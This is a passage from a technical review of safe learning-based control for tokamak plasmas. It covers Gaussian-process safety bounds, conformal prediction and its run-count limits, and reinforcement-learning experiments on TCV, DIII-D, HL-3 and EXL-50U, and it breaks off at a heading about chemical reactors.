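No finite dataset can justify such a band for an arbitrary function, which could do anything between two measurements. The proofs therefore assume that f is smooth, as measured by a norm that belongs to the kernel k. For a function f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), the squared norm is

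‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

If B is at least as large as this norm, the band is valid with

β = B + √( ln det(I + K/σₙ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ),

provided the measurement noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σₙ². The determinant grows as the plant supplies informative data. Engineers can calculate the square root from the data and the chosen δ, but they have to supply B.

The norm is large for functions that change abruptly. With the common squared-exponential kernel and a variance of 1, a function that goes from +1 to −1 over one length scale has a norm of at least 2.25. If it makes the same change over a tenth of a length scale, the norm is at least 20. With δ at 1%, β is at least 5.3 in the first case and 23 in the second. A plasma that responds smoothly in most conditions and sharply near a limit would need a very wide band everywhere.

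### How SafeMPC keeps a way back

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses these bounds in a controller called SafeMPC. The controller combines a known, approximate model of the plant with a Gaussian process for that model's errors. It predicts a sequence of ellipsoids rather than a single path, and each ellipsoid should contain the plant's state at that step.

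To get from one ellipsoid to the next, SafeMPC moves it according to a linear version of the known model and then enlarges it in each direction by

d = β·σ + ½·L₁·l² + L₂·l,

where l is the distance from the centre of the old ellipsoid to its farthest edge. The first term covers the uncertainty at the centre. The others allow for the curvature of the known model, limited by L₁, and for how quickly the unknown part can vary across the ellipsoid, limited by L₂. Because the band covers the whole function at once, the method doesn't need to assume that errors at different steps are independent.

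A plan is acceptable only if every ellipsoid stays within the plant's limits and the last one lies inside a safe region, where a backup controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. SafeMPC carries out the plan's first action and then plans again. If it can't find a new acceptable plan, it follows the rest of the old one and then hands over to the backup controller. So if the band is valid, SafeMPC can always return the plant to the safe region. This guarantee covers the whole period of operation, whereas an ordinary chance constraint limits the risk separately at each step.

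Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea on a simulated cart that balances a pole and must not overshoot the end of its rail. Their controller, SafeMPC, planned a two-step return path and a longer path for performance, which had to start with the same action. The comparison controller used chance constraints without a return path. Each version ran 48 times. The cost measures how far the cart stayed from its target in successful runs, so lower is better.

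| Steps in the performance plan | Failures without a return path | Failures with a return path | Cost without | Cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With the longest plan, the return path prevented every failure and raised the cost by only 7%. But with no failures in 48 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. The theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to these runs, because Koller and colleagues set β to 2 in both papers instead of using the proven value, which they said can be too conservative. They also designed the backup controller from the cart's true equations, which would not be available for a real plant.

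The return path would be much harder on a tokamak. The obvious safe region is a plasma that operators have shut down, so the return path would be a ramp-down, which takes about a second, or 40 steps of 25 milliseconds. In Koller and colleagues' tests on a pendulum, even a five-step return path made the controller too cautious, because the ellipsoids had grown so large. Most of the disruptions in JET's high-current baseline shots also happened during the ramp-down.

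### When β comes from a rule of thumb

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when β is wrong in SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by trying settings on the real plant. SafeOpt judges which settings are safe from the lower edge of the band and a limit on how fast performance can change between settings. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of replaced the proven β with a rule of thumb, often a constant of 2, 3 or 4.

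The first test of the band itself used 100 random functions, with 10,000 noisy datasets for each. With β at 2, the true function left the band at one or more points in 27% of the datasets on average. This rate varied enormously between functions, so success on one problem would be little evidence of success on the next.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function and counted the runs in which it tried at least one unsafe setting. For the two versions that used the formula, δ was 1%.

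| How β was set | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with B too small (2.5) | 1,338 |
| Formula with the true norm as B | 0 |

The middle row is the most worrying for a real plant. An engineer who uses the proper formula but underestimates B gets an unsafe run 13% of the time, compared with a theoretical maximum of 1%. The theory works in the last row, but it relied on a norm that the researchers knew only because they had constructed the function themselves.

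In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers currently can't derive B from what they know about a plant. A very high guess makes the band so wide that the algorithm can't show that any new setting is safe and stops exploring, and without a feel for the norm, nobody knows what counts as high. Tuning β by trial and error would require the unsafe trials that the method exists to prevent.

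Their alternative, LoSBO, needs only a limit L on how fast the performance can change with the settings and a limit E on the measurement noise. If a trial at setting x gave a measured performance y, and h is the lowest safe value, then a new setting x′ is safe as long as

y − E − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

Suppose a shot stays 0.30 below a β_N limit, the measurement is accurate to 0.05, and each extra megawatt of heating raises β_N by at most 0.10. The margin is then at least 0.25, so the next shot may use up to 2.5 megawatts more. The Gaussian process still determines which settings to try, but an error in its uncertainty band can no longer make an unsafe setting look safe.

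A plasma physicist can debate whether 0.10 per megawatt is a reasonable limit, but can hardly do the same for a norm. The rule still fails if the plasma responds abruptly, for example when it enters or leaves its high-confinement state. LoSBO also never removes a setting from its safe set. This is correct if the plant doesn't change, but a setting that was safe last month may be unsafe after a wall repair.

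### Learning the smoothness and the dynamics online

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates B from data instead of guessing it. The algorithm generates many random functions that agree with the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each, and uses one of the largest as B. With about 660 random functions, the theory gives 99% confidence that B is large enough with a probability of at least 99%. Generating that many is easy because it takes only computing time. The team tested the algorithm in simulations and on a real pendulum.

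The proof assumes that the norm of the real function behaves like one more draw from the distribution of the random functions' norms. Engineers choose how to generate the random functions, so the guarantee would fail if the plant's response were sharper than nearly all of them. The method replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a family of functions, which is easier to inspect because an engineer can plot the functions and judge whether they resemble the plant's response.

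Safe tuning methods usually return the plant to a known starting point after each trial. Today's tokamaks do this between shots, but a power plant that runs for weeks could not. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns the dynamics in one continuous run. The method allows only plans that are safe and end in a safe region under all dynamics that fit inside the band.

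Among these plans, it picks one that would reach a state with high uncertainty under at least one of the possible dynamics. The controller learns from the measurement if the plant reaches that state, and from the difference between the predicted and actual paths if it doesn't. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the model becomes accurate enough in finite time for nearly optimal control, up to a tolerance that depends on the noise. They demonstrate the method on simulated car racing and drone flight.

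The guarantee still requires a known B for every state variable. Exploration can also reach only policies connected to the starting policy by a continuous series of safe ones. If a high-performance plasma is stable but every route to it crosses an unstable region, exploration will never reach it. Like SafeMPC and SafeOpt, the method assumes that the dynamics are unknown but fixed, so none of these proofs covers a machine whose dynamics drift.

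### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about smoothness and about the shape of the errors. It uses the model's past mistakes to decide how wide the intervals should be. The basic version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for an allowed miss rate α:

1. Fit the model, and choose a score that is high when a prediction is bad, such as |y − μ|/σ.
2. Collect n new cases that played no part in the fitting, and calculate the score of each.
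3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, the prediction region contains every outcome with a score of q or less. With the score above, it is the interval μ ± qσ.

For example, with 99 past cases and a miss rate of 1%, k is 99, so the threshold is the largest score. If that score is 3.1, the interval is μ ± 3.1σ. If only an upper limit is needed, (y − μ)/σ is a better score because it ignores outcomes lower than predicted.

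The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is among the k lowest with probability at least 1 − α. A poor model makes the intervals wide, but they still have the promised coverage.

As with an ordinary calibration check, this coverage is an average, so the intervals can still be too narrow near a limit.

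### How many runs a guarantee needs

The threshold has to be one of the n scores, so k can't be larger than n. This requires (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, or

α ≥ 1/(n + 1).

If engineers ask for a lower risk, the rule gives an infinite threshold and the interval includes every possible outcome. With 311 calibration runs, the lowest risk they can certify is 1/312, or about 0.3%. With five runs it is 1/6, or about 17%. (The section on real tokamaks explains where the figures 311 and five come from.)

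Even this is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. A set that happens to contain no really bad run gives a threshold that is too low. The last column of the table gives the risk the engineers can rule out with 95% confidence for the set they have. In both columns, the threshold is the largest score.

| Independent calibration runs | Lowest risk, on average over calibration sets | Lowest risk, with 95% confidence |
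|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 99 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 311 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A project that aims to limit disruptions to about 1% of shots, as ITER does, would therefore need 99 independent runs for the average guarantee and 299 for the stronger one. A better model makes the region narrower, but neither a better model nor a better score can reduce the number of runs needed unless engineers add an assumption about the shape of the errors.

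The runs also have to be independent. Shots from the same day share the same wall condition and the same broken equipment, so 311 shots from a few days of operation provide less evidence than the table suggests. Counting time steps instead of shots would be a much worse mistake, because 311 shots of 200 steps each contain 62,200 predictions, which would seem to certify a risk of 0.002%.

### Versions for trajectories, drift and different states

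*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that time steps are not exchangeable because successive states depend on each other, their distribution changes as the system evolves, and prediction errors can build up over a rollout. The simplest solution is the tube method described earlier, which scores each whole run by its largest error.

The largest raw error usually comes late in a run, so a tube sized by it is wider than necessary at the start. Dividing each error by the model's predicted σ for that step reduces this problem. The guarantee still holds even if σ is badly calibrated, but a better σ gives a narrower tube.

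Whole-trajectory scores don't help if the machine drifts. Adaptive conformal prediction deals with drift by changing the miss rate it aims for as results come in. Li, Menacho and Rodríguez (2025), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction Intervals Over Trajectory Ensembles*, give the standard update rule as

α(t+1) = α(t) − γ·(miss(t) − α),

where miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers α(t) and makes the next interval wider. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.02, one miss lowers α(t) by 0.019 and each hit raises it by 0.001, so the intervals hold their width if there is one miss for every 19 hits.

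This rule brings the average miss rate towards 5% however the plant changes, but the guarantee is weak over short periods. Adding up the updates shows that the average is within 0.97/(γT) of the target after T steps. This bound is half a percentage point after 10,000 steps, but 24 points after the 200 steps of a five-second flat top, so up to 29% of the outcomes in the flat top could fall outside their intervals. Those misses could all occur in one dangerous stretch of about a second and a half.

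The rule reacts only after a miss, which is too late if the miss was the start of a disruption. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that adaptive methods generally can't give probabilistic guarantees for control. Adaptive methods are more useful far from the limits, where a miss does no harm and operators can learn from it that the model has become overconfident. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses the adaptive version because exchangeability easily fails when a model predicts a dynamic system over time.

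Li and colleagues extend the method to models that produce many sampled trajectories. Their score is the distance from the real outcome to the nearest sample, and the prediction region is a set of small intervals, one around each sample. If a plasma could either stay in its high-confinement state or fall out of it, the region can have two separate parts instead of one wide interval covering both outcomes.

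The method also coordinates the intervals for different horizons (numbers of steps ahead), which the standard rule adjusts separately. At each step it calculates a range of permitted values of α(t) for every horizon, then picks a combination that keeps the intervals narrow and gives good coverage across all horizons. The long-run guarantee holds for any choice within the ranges.

Local versions give different states different thresholds. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* cites a proof that no finite dataset can guarantee the right coverage in each state unless the region includes everything. Its method trains a decision tree on part of the data to divide states and actions into groups with similar errors, then calculates a threshold for each group from the remaining data.

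Engineers need enough cases in each group to certify a low risk there. With all 311 shots together, the lowest risk they can certify is 0.3%. If they divide the shots evenly into ten groups of about 31, the lowest they can certify within each group is about 3%. For a group of ten shots near a pressure limit, it would be 9%.

That method is for robots and groups situations by what the robot's camera shows instead of by location. The robot can then use data from similar-looking places, so it doesn't have to drive over every icy road to learn that its predictions are less certain on ice. The guarantee assumes that ice is equally slippery everywhere. The equivalent for fusion would be to group shots from several tokamaks by their measured conditions. This would supply more data near the limits, but it would assume that plasmas with the same measurements behave alike in different machines.

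### When the controller changes the data

Using the threshold in the controller can break exchangeability even if the machine itself stays the same. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes the usual sequence for robots and vehicles. Engineers record calibration runs with a controller that keeps no margin, calculate the margin they need, and add it to the controller. Other road users react to the more cautious vehicle, so the new runs come from a different distribution than the calibration runs. The paper calls this an endogenous shift because the change in the controller caused it. In a plasma, the shift arises because different heating commands lead to different states, which changes the distribution of the model's errors.

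Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, propose changing the policy in small steps and recalibrating after each one. They begin with a margin large enough to be safe and run the resulting policy n times to get a conformal threshold q. The margin for the next policy is then

q + b · (largest change in any action),

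where b limits how far the trajectory can move for each unit of change in the actions. Suppose q is 0.10 in β_N, and each megawatt of extra heating can shift β_N by at most 0.05 at any point in the shot. If the new policy changes the heating by up to 0.4 megawatts, its margin has to be 0.12. The engineers can run the new policy with that margin, recalibrate, and take another step.

The number of runs needed is a problem for fusion. Certifying a 1% risk takes at least 99 runs under each new policy. At the pace of the DIII-D experiment, eight shots in two hours, that is about 25 hours of machine time per step. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a stronger guarantee, which holds with high confidence for the particular calibration set, but their formula needs about 15,000 runs for a 1% risk at 95% confidence. The exact calculation behind the table above needs only 299. To use the method, engineers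 also have to know b, another limit on how fast the plant can respond.

Engineers can instead reuse old calibration runs by weighting them. Each run's weight is the frequency of its conditions under the new policy divided by their frequency under the old one, and engineers calculate the threshold from the weighted scores. Suppose 2% of the calibration shots ran close to a limit, but half the shots under the new policy will. Each calibration shot near the limit then gets a weight of 25, and the others get about 0.5. For a new shot near the limit, the lowest risk engineers can certify with 311 calibration runs rises from 0.3% to 25/(311 + 25), or about 7%.

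The weights are hard to calculate, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that this difficulty, especially with many variables, has held back the practical use of conformal methods under distribution shift. The first shots at a new plasma current have no calibration data to weight, because no calibration shot ran under those conditions.

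## What happened when such models were used on real tokamaks

Several teams have run working tokamaks with schedules or policies based on learned dynamics models. In the experiments below, they used the model before or between shots, and none of the controllers calculated a safety margin from the model's predictive distribution while the plasma was running. Where uncertainty affected the schedule or policy, it was mostly because the team varied the simulated shots used for training.

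### A shutdown schedule for TCV

In 2024, Wang and colleagues wanted to ramp down plasmas on the TCV tokamak that had a β_N above 2 and a density near the Greenwald limit. With the existing schedule, these plasmas disrupted while they still had 4 kilojoules of energy and carried about 80,000 of their 140,000 amperes. The team wanted to reduce the current to 40,000 amperes and the energy to 0.5 kilojoules.

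The dynamics model combined equations for the plasma's energy and particle content with neural networks for the terms physicists know least well. One network could adjust the predicted confinement times by up to 25% either way. Another predicted the vertical growth rate, which measures how fast the plasma would drift up or down without correction.

The team trained the model on 311 past ramp-downs and checked it on 131 others. Only five past shots came close to the relevant high-performance conditions, and all five had incomplete ramp-downs. The earlier calculation of the lowest risk that engineers can certify used 311 and five as counts of calibration runs, which was generous because shots used to fit a model can't also serve as calibration runs.

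The equations give a single forecast, so the team added uncertainty by drawing random multipliers for the main terms in each simulated ramp-down. The standard deviation was 7.5% for the energy and particle confinement times and 50% for the radiated power, based on the model's past prediction errors. The team guessed other spreads, such as the one for the heating power below which the plasma leaves its high-confinement state. Half of the simulated ramp-downs started in that state.

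Each multiplier had its own independent distribution. That may be unrealistic, since a plasma that keeps its energy longer than predicted may also keep its particles longer.

An evolutionary algorithm then searched for a schedule of current, shape and heating that did well across the simulated ramp-downs. Schedules received a small penalty for exceeding 0.8 of the Greenwald limit and a penalty 50 times as large for exceeding the limit itself. These penalties applied only if the chance of a violation was above 5%.

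The experiment took nine shots:

| Shot | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 81635 | First optimised schedule | Reached the goal before disrupting, but with poor control of the plasma's position |
| 81741, 81745 | Tests to find the cause | Led the team to a software fault |
| 81751 | Corrected software | Disrupted after a loss of vertical control |
| 81830 | Uncertainty about the plasma-wall gap | Successful, apart from a current spike at the very end caused by another software fault |
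| 82875, 82876 | Retrained model and schedule | Successful |
| 82877 | Starting current of 170,000 amperes | Successful despite a heating failure |
| 82878 | Same starting current | Successful |

The position fault came from an old term in the control software that was proportional to 1/I_p², which grows twelvefold when the current falls from 140,000 to 40,000 amperes. This was a programming error, and a better estimate of the plasma's uncertainty would not have removed it.

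### How a missing uncertainty cost a shot

Shot 81751 failed for a different reason. The schedule looked safe as long as the gap between the plasma and the inner wall was exactly as planned, but in the experiment the gap was slightly off, and the vertical growth rate rose about tenfold. The team had left errors in this gap out of the uncertainty model, so the algorithm could not account for how sensitive the schedule was to them.

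Wang and colleagues then added a distribution of gap errors and searched again for a schedule. They based the distribution on control errors in the shot database, so they could probably have estimated it from past shots before the failure. The new schedule shrank the plasma's minor radius less. This kept the plasma closer to the outer wall, which helps to stabilise it when it shifts outward unexpectedly.

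Shot 82875 had similar gap errors, but its growth rate hardly changed. With no gap error, the failed schedule had the lower growth rate of the two, so a planner that ignored gap errors would have rated it more stable. The comparison is imperfect because the team also retrained the model between the two shots, but the measurements directly show the difference in sensitivity to gap errors.

### A higher current and a heating failure

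For the last two shots, the team raised the starting current by about 20%, to 170,000 amperes. The model had no ramp-down data for these conditions, and the team recorded the model's predictions before the shots. In shot 82878, the measurements mostly stayed within the predicted range, and the energy and density forecasts were accurate. The largest errors came from poor control of the plasma's shape, which also made the plasma leave its high-confinement state earlier than expected.

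The uncertainty model had assigned less uncertainty to that transition at the new current than at the old one. The multiplier for the transition threshold had a standard deviation of 0.15 at 140,000 amperes but only 0.10 at 170,000, although one would normally assume more uncertainty in untried conditions.

Shot 82877 went further outside the predictions. It lost neutral-beam power, and a tearing mode was already present when the ramp-down began. The uncertainty model included neither event. The plasma still shut down safely, but Wang and colleagues call this fortunate and don't credit the design.

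They want future schedules to withstand more faults of this kind, because a survey of JET found that hardware failures contributed to many disruptions. Adding such faults to the simulated ramp-downs may not be enough. Suppose the beam fails in 3% of the simulations, every failure leads to a violation, and nothing else does. The chance of a violation is then below the 5% threshold, so the algorithm incurs no penalty and can leave the schedule vulnerable to beam failure. Engineers would have to simulate failures more often than they really occur, or set a separate risk limit for the ramp-downs that include one.

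### What nine shots can establish

Wang and colleagues compared their shots with the five earlier high-performance ones. Their plasmas ended with significantly less stored energy (p = 0.0025). They also ended at a lower current, but this difference was significant only when the two debugging shots were excluded (p = 0.024, or 0.12 with them included). The team urges caution because the samples are small and a tokamak's behaviour drifts.

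The last five shots all succeeded, but the team changed the schedule, the model and the starting current along the way. Even five successes in independent repeats of one schedule would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence.

The experiment is better evidence for the fast simulator than for reinforcement learning. The optimised schedules were fairly simple, and Wang and colleagues suspect that a human expert with the same simulator could have found similar ones.

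Wang, So and colleagues had developed the method on simulations of SPARC, a tokamak designed to release more fusion energy than its heating systems supply. In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (2024), they trained a model on 336 ramp-downs from the simulator RAPTOR, varied the model's physics at random, and used it to train a policy. The policy then worked in RAPTOR, with small violations of some limits. Since RAPTOR had also produced the training data, this test could not reveal any errors in RAPTOR. On TCV, the gap errors and the heating failure were discovered only when the method was used on the machine.

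Before the TCV work, Mehta and co-authors (2024) optimised ramp-downs on DIII-D without a predictive model of the plasma. According to Wang and colleagues, the DIII-D team adjusted three control variables with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. The plasmas ended at lower currents, and small adjustments made a large difference. But all the reported shots were at low performance, where a failed trial does little damage.

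### Comparing training methods on DIII-D

Sonker and colleagues used a much larger dataset to control the rotation profile on DIII-D, which is how fast the plasma rotates at each depth from centre to edge. Rotation affects stability, and conventional controllers usually regulate only its average. The dynamics model was an ensemble of 25 recurrent networks, trained on resampled data from about 18,000 shots. The policy adjusted the neutral beams' power and torque, the gas valve and the microwave heating.

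The team trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. Each simulated shot used one of the 25 networks throughout, with new random errors drawn at every step using that network's σ. The team assumed that the real plasma's behaviour lay within the range of the 25 networks' predictions, and did not penalise the policy for entering uncertain states.

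The study compared 13 training methods on simulated versions of three past shots. The table shows the typical error in tracking the rotation profile for seven of these methods, with standard errors of about 0.7 or less.

| Method | How it deals with uncertainty | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Practises on all 25 networks | 29.5 |
| EDAC | Learns directly from the records and distrusts uncertain estimates of future reward | 32.1 |
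| MOBILE | Penalises uncertain predictions | 33.0 |
| Imitation of past shots | Ignores it | 36.5 |
| RAMBO | Trains against unfavourable versions of the model | 40.1 |
| MOPO | Penalises uncertain predictions | 84.6 |
| ROMBRL | Adapts the model to make the policy more robust | 91.4 |

Sonker and colleagues conclude that conservative penalties made the policies too cautious. MOPO's result fits that explanation, but MOBILE also uses a penalty and came within 12% of PPO, so the problem may have been the form or strength of MOPO's penalty.

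More importantly, the team scored every policy inside the same 25 networks, averaging their predictions at each step. Because these networks also served as the plant in this test, there were no model errors for an uncertainty penalty to protect against. If all 25 overestimated how much gas slows the rotation, a policy that relied too heavily on the gas valve would still have scored well. The comparison therefore can't show whether penalties would help on the real machine.

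*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced ROMBRL, had also used a learned DIII-D model as the "ground truth" for its tokamak tests. Experiments on the machine are too scarce to compare a dozen methods, so researchers have little choice but to use a learned model. They could at least score the policies in a model that none of the methods had used.

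### The rotation policy on the machine

The team reports one shot with the PPO policy, number 203022. The policy took over after 1.5 seconds, and the target changed at 3 and 4.5 seconds. At the first change, the policy reduced the torque slightly and let in much more gas, and the rotation fell towards the new target. But a steady offset remained between the measured and target profiles. The rotation near the centre also jumped after the second change, for reasons the team could not identify.

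Sonker and colleagues attribute much of the difference between simulation and experiment to the measurements. The policy was trained on smooth profiles that analysts reconstruct after a shot, but on the machine it received noisier estimates calculated in real time. The team had added random noise to the policy's inputs to prepare it for this. That may not have prepared it for any systematic difference between the two kinds of profile, which, unlike random noise, would not average out over many steps.

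The microwave and beam equipment also malfunctioned during the session. In a simulated repeat with the smooth profiles, the policy tracked its targets much better. That fits the team's explanation but doesn't rule out an error in the dynamics model, because the simulation used the same model.

### A second model as a check

A follow-up, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (Sonker, Hu and colleagues, 2026), dealt with both the measurements and the scoring. The team trained a separate network on paired data from about 5,000 shots to turn the smooth profiles into realistic real-time ones. The network's uncertainty intervals were slightly too wide. On held-back data, its 68% intervals contained 74% of the real-time values and its 95% intervals 96%.

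The team reported explained variance for the dynamics model itself, instead of such figures. For the main component of the rotation profile, explained variance fell from 0.99 one step ahead to 0.65 after 20 steps (0.4 seconds).

They again trained policies on 25 recurrent networks, but scored the policies both on those networks and on a transformer, a network that uses past inputs directly instead of carrying a memory forward. The table gives the total reward for tracking rotation. Values closer to zero are better, and the standard errors ranged from 12 to 35.

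| What the policy receives besides current measurements and targets | Score in the recurrent networks | Score in the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the dynamics model's memory | −299 | −345 |
| The time since the start of the shot | −316 | −418 |
| Its own learned memory | −362 | −441 |
| The last ten states and actions | −375 | −469 |
| Nothing else | −383 | −372 |

The simplest policy came last in the recurrent networks but second in the transformer, ahead of three policies that had previously ranked above it. A ranking can therefore depend on the peculiarities of the learned model used for testing. The team's preferred policy, which uses the dynamics model's memory, came first in both, but its lead over the simplest policy in the transformer was only about 1.4 standard errors. The transformer learned from the same shots as the recurrent networks, so comparing the two can't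 reveal errors that come from the data.

The study also shows why these teams train policies in advance. In simulation, a controller that planned during the shot with the same dynamics model did about as well as the best policy (−304 compared with −299). But it took 42 milliseconds to make each decision, while the policy took 0.3. DIII-D's control system requires a decision every 20 milliseconds, and the measurements take up 8 to 11 of those.

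The team tested the final policy in two shots on DIII-D. In the rotation shot, the typical error was 27 kilometres per second, or 20% of the average target. The shot began with a large spike in the rotation signal, which the team attributes mostly to faulty measurements. The policy cut the beam power in response and overshot.

In the other shot, the policy tracked a target for electron temperature and did worse, with a typical error of 52% of the average target. The temperature was already rising sharply when the policy took over, and on average it stayed 0.56 kiloelectronvolts above the target. This offset accounts for about 60% of the squared error, even though the reward included a term meant to prevent steady offsets. The team presents both shots as demonstrations and notes that training had not covered sensor or actuator failures.

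### Coil control on HL-3 and EXL-50U

The coil voltages that shape a plasma must be set much more often, once every millisecond. Wu and colleagues trained a policy for HL-3 on their five-member ensemble in 22 minutes. They rewarded it for tracking its targets and penalised it for undesirable coil currents, but not for entering states where the members' predictions disagreed. A fixed rule limited the change in any voltage to 20 volts per millisecond, whatever the policy's output.

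The team describes two shots. In the longer one, the policy controlled the plasma for 400 milliseconds. The handover from the conventional controller briefly disturbed the plasma current, but the policy corrected this and tracked the shape well. In the other, the policy had control for 100 milliseconds and had to reach a triangularity (how D-shaped the cross-section is) 0.2 lower than in training, which it did in about 50 milliseconds. These are good results for control near familiar conditions, but the shots didn't test the model at the higher currents where its predictions had failed, or show whether disagreement between the members would have warned of trouble.

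A similar handover went less well on EXL-50U, a compact tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN. *From Forecasting to Feedback* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows a shot in which the plasma drifted from its target after a learned controller took over at 1.6 seconds. Control had stayed within tolerance in the learned model, and a model of this kind had also followed a recorded shot accurately for 1,314 steps.

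To study the mismatch, the team used a physics-based simulator in place of the tokamak. They trained dynamics models on four datasets of equal size, trained a policy in each model, and ran every policy in the simulator under six conditions.

| What varied in the training data | Forecast error | Runs completed | Average share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither physics nor current target | 0.83 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% |
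| Physics | 0.71 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% |
| Current target | 0.65 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% |
| Both | 0.38 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% |

The model with by far the best forecasts did not produce the best policy. The order of the last three rows means little, however, since each of those policies failed once and their averages differ only because the failures came at different times. It is safer to conclude that halving the forecast error did not clearly improve control.

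Shi and colleagues found a larger effect when they randomly disturbed the policies' actions during training, which engineers often do to make a policy robust. Policies trained this way completed only 5 of 24 runs, compared with 19 of 24 for the others. On TCV, training with variation helped when the team there added the particular error that had caused a failure. General noise may be a poor substitute for the specific error, though Shi and colleagues tried only one noise setting and trained one policy for each case.

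### Pressure and tearing modes

Researchers have also used learned models to control pressure and avoid tearing modes on DIII-D. Char and co-authors (2023) trained policies on learned models to control β_N and differential rotation (differences in speed between parts of the plasma). Sonker and colleagues extended this work to the full rotation profile.

Chung's tests showed that researchers have designed DIII-D policies with badly calibrated models. A policy can sometimes work despite such a model, because it receives plasma measurements at every step and can correct for wrong predictions. A safety margin calculated from the same model's predictive distribution would not have this correction.

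Seo and co-authors (2024) trained a policy to keep the pressure high while avoiding tearing modes. According to Wu and colleagues, the policy's reward depended partly on a learned model's prediction of how likely a tearing mode was. The policy set the beam power and the target triangularity. The trade-off between pressure and stability therefore depends on the predicted probability. If the model predicts a 5% chance in conditions where tearing modes occur 20% of the time, the policy will learn to accept too much pressure.

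Both approaches rely on the model during training, unlike the eight-shot tearing-mode test by Sonker and colleagues, which corrected the model between shots.

### A policy that tolerates model error

Other researchers try to make the policy depend less on an accurate model. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained a policy in a physics-based simulation of an ITER-sized plasma. It controlled the stored energy and the safety factor near the edge while the simulation randomly varied the plasma's properties and the actuators' actual output. The policy has not run on a real machine.

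The policy brought both quantities to within 5% of their targets in 85 of 100 simulated runs. Without retraining it, Choi and colleagues then simultaneously changed the heat-transport model, the density, the conditions near the plasma's edge and the share of beam power that the plasma absorbs. The typical error rose from 3.2% to 5.3% with one alternative transport model and to 4.3% with another, although the sets of targets also differed. This suggests that a policy that reacts to measurements can tolerate a moderately wrong model.

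The same policy was much less resilient to a wrong sensor. In one test, the stored-energy reading was 50 megajoules too low. The policy raised the heating until the reading was close to its target of 270 megajoules, so the true energy settled at about 318 megajoules, 18% too high. As Choi and colleagues say, this is evidence that the policy uses feedback. But near a pressure limit, the same response would push the plasma towards the limit while the controller showed it on target. Training the policy with biased sensors may not help unless it has another measurement that reveals the bias.

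### Tracing a failure to its cause

Only one of the failures in these experiments, the loss of TCV shot 81751, clearly came from a wrong uncertainty model. The causes of the offsets on DIII-D and the drift on EXL-50U are less certain, because a bad sensor, a weak actuator or a wrong model can each keep a plasma off its target.

Engineers can separate these causes by replaying the shot. They first compare what the actuators delivered with what the controller requested, which reveals most hardware faults. They then rerun the dynamics model with the delivered values and compare its predictive distribution with the best measurements available after the shot. If the plasma stayed within the predicted range, the fault lay outside the model, but if it went well beyond that range, the model's uncertainty was too narrow for those conditions.

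Suppose a beam delivers 3 megawatts instead of the requested 4, and β_N ends up at 2.5 instead of 2.8. If the replay with 3 megawatts predicts 2.52 with a σ of 0.05, the missing power explains the shortfall. If it predicts 2.70 with the same σ, the measured β_N is four standard deviations below the prediction, and the missing power accounts for only a third of the shortfall.

Wu and colleagues replayed the HL-3 triangularity shot in this way and found that the model reproduced the trend, but they did not test its error bars. The TCV team tested their model more strictly by recording the predicted range before the shots at higher current. However, they judged the agreement from plots and did not count how many measurements fell within a stated interval. With two shots at that current, such a count would have provided little evidence about a 5% risk.

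## How chemical reactors, fission plants and cooling systems compare

Controllers of cooling systems in real buildings have run for months at a time using their models' uncertainty to reject actions. None of the tokamak controllers described so far did this while the plasma was running. For chemical reactors, researchers have developed more careful ways to set safety margins, but they have tested the methods below only in simulation. In fission, learned models can now forecast the state of a research reactor, but they don't control power stations.

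### Margins for a batch of algae

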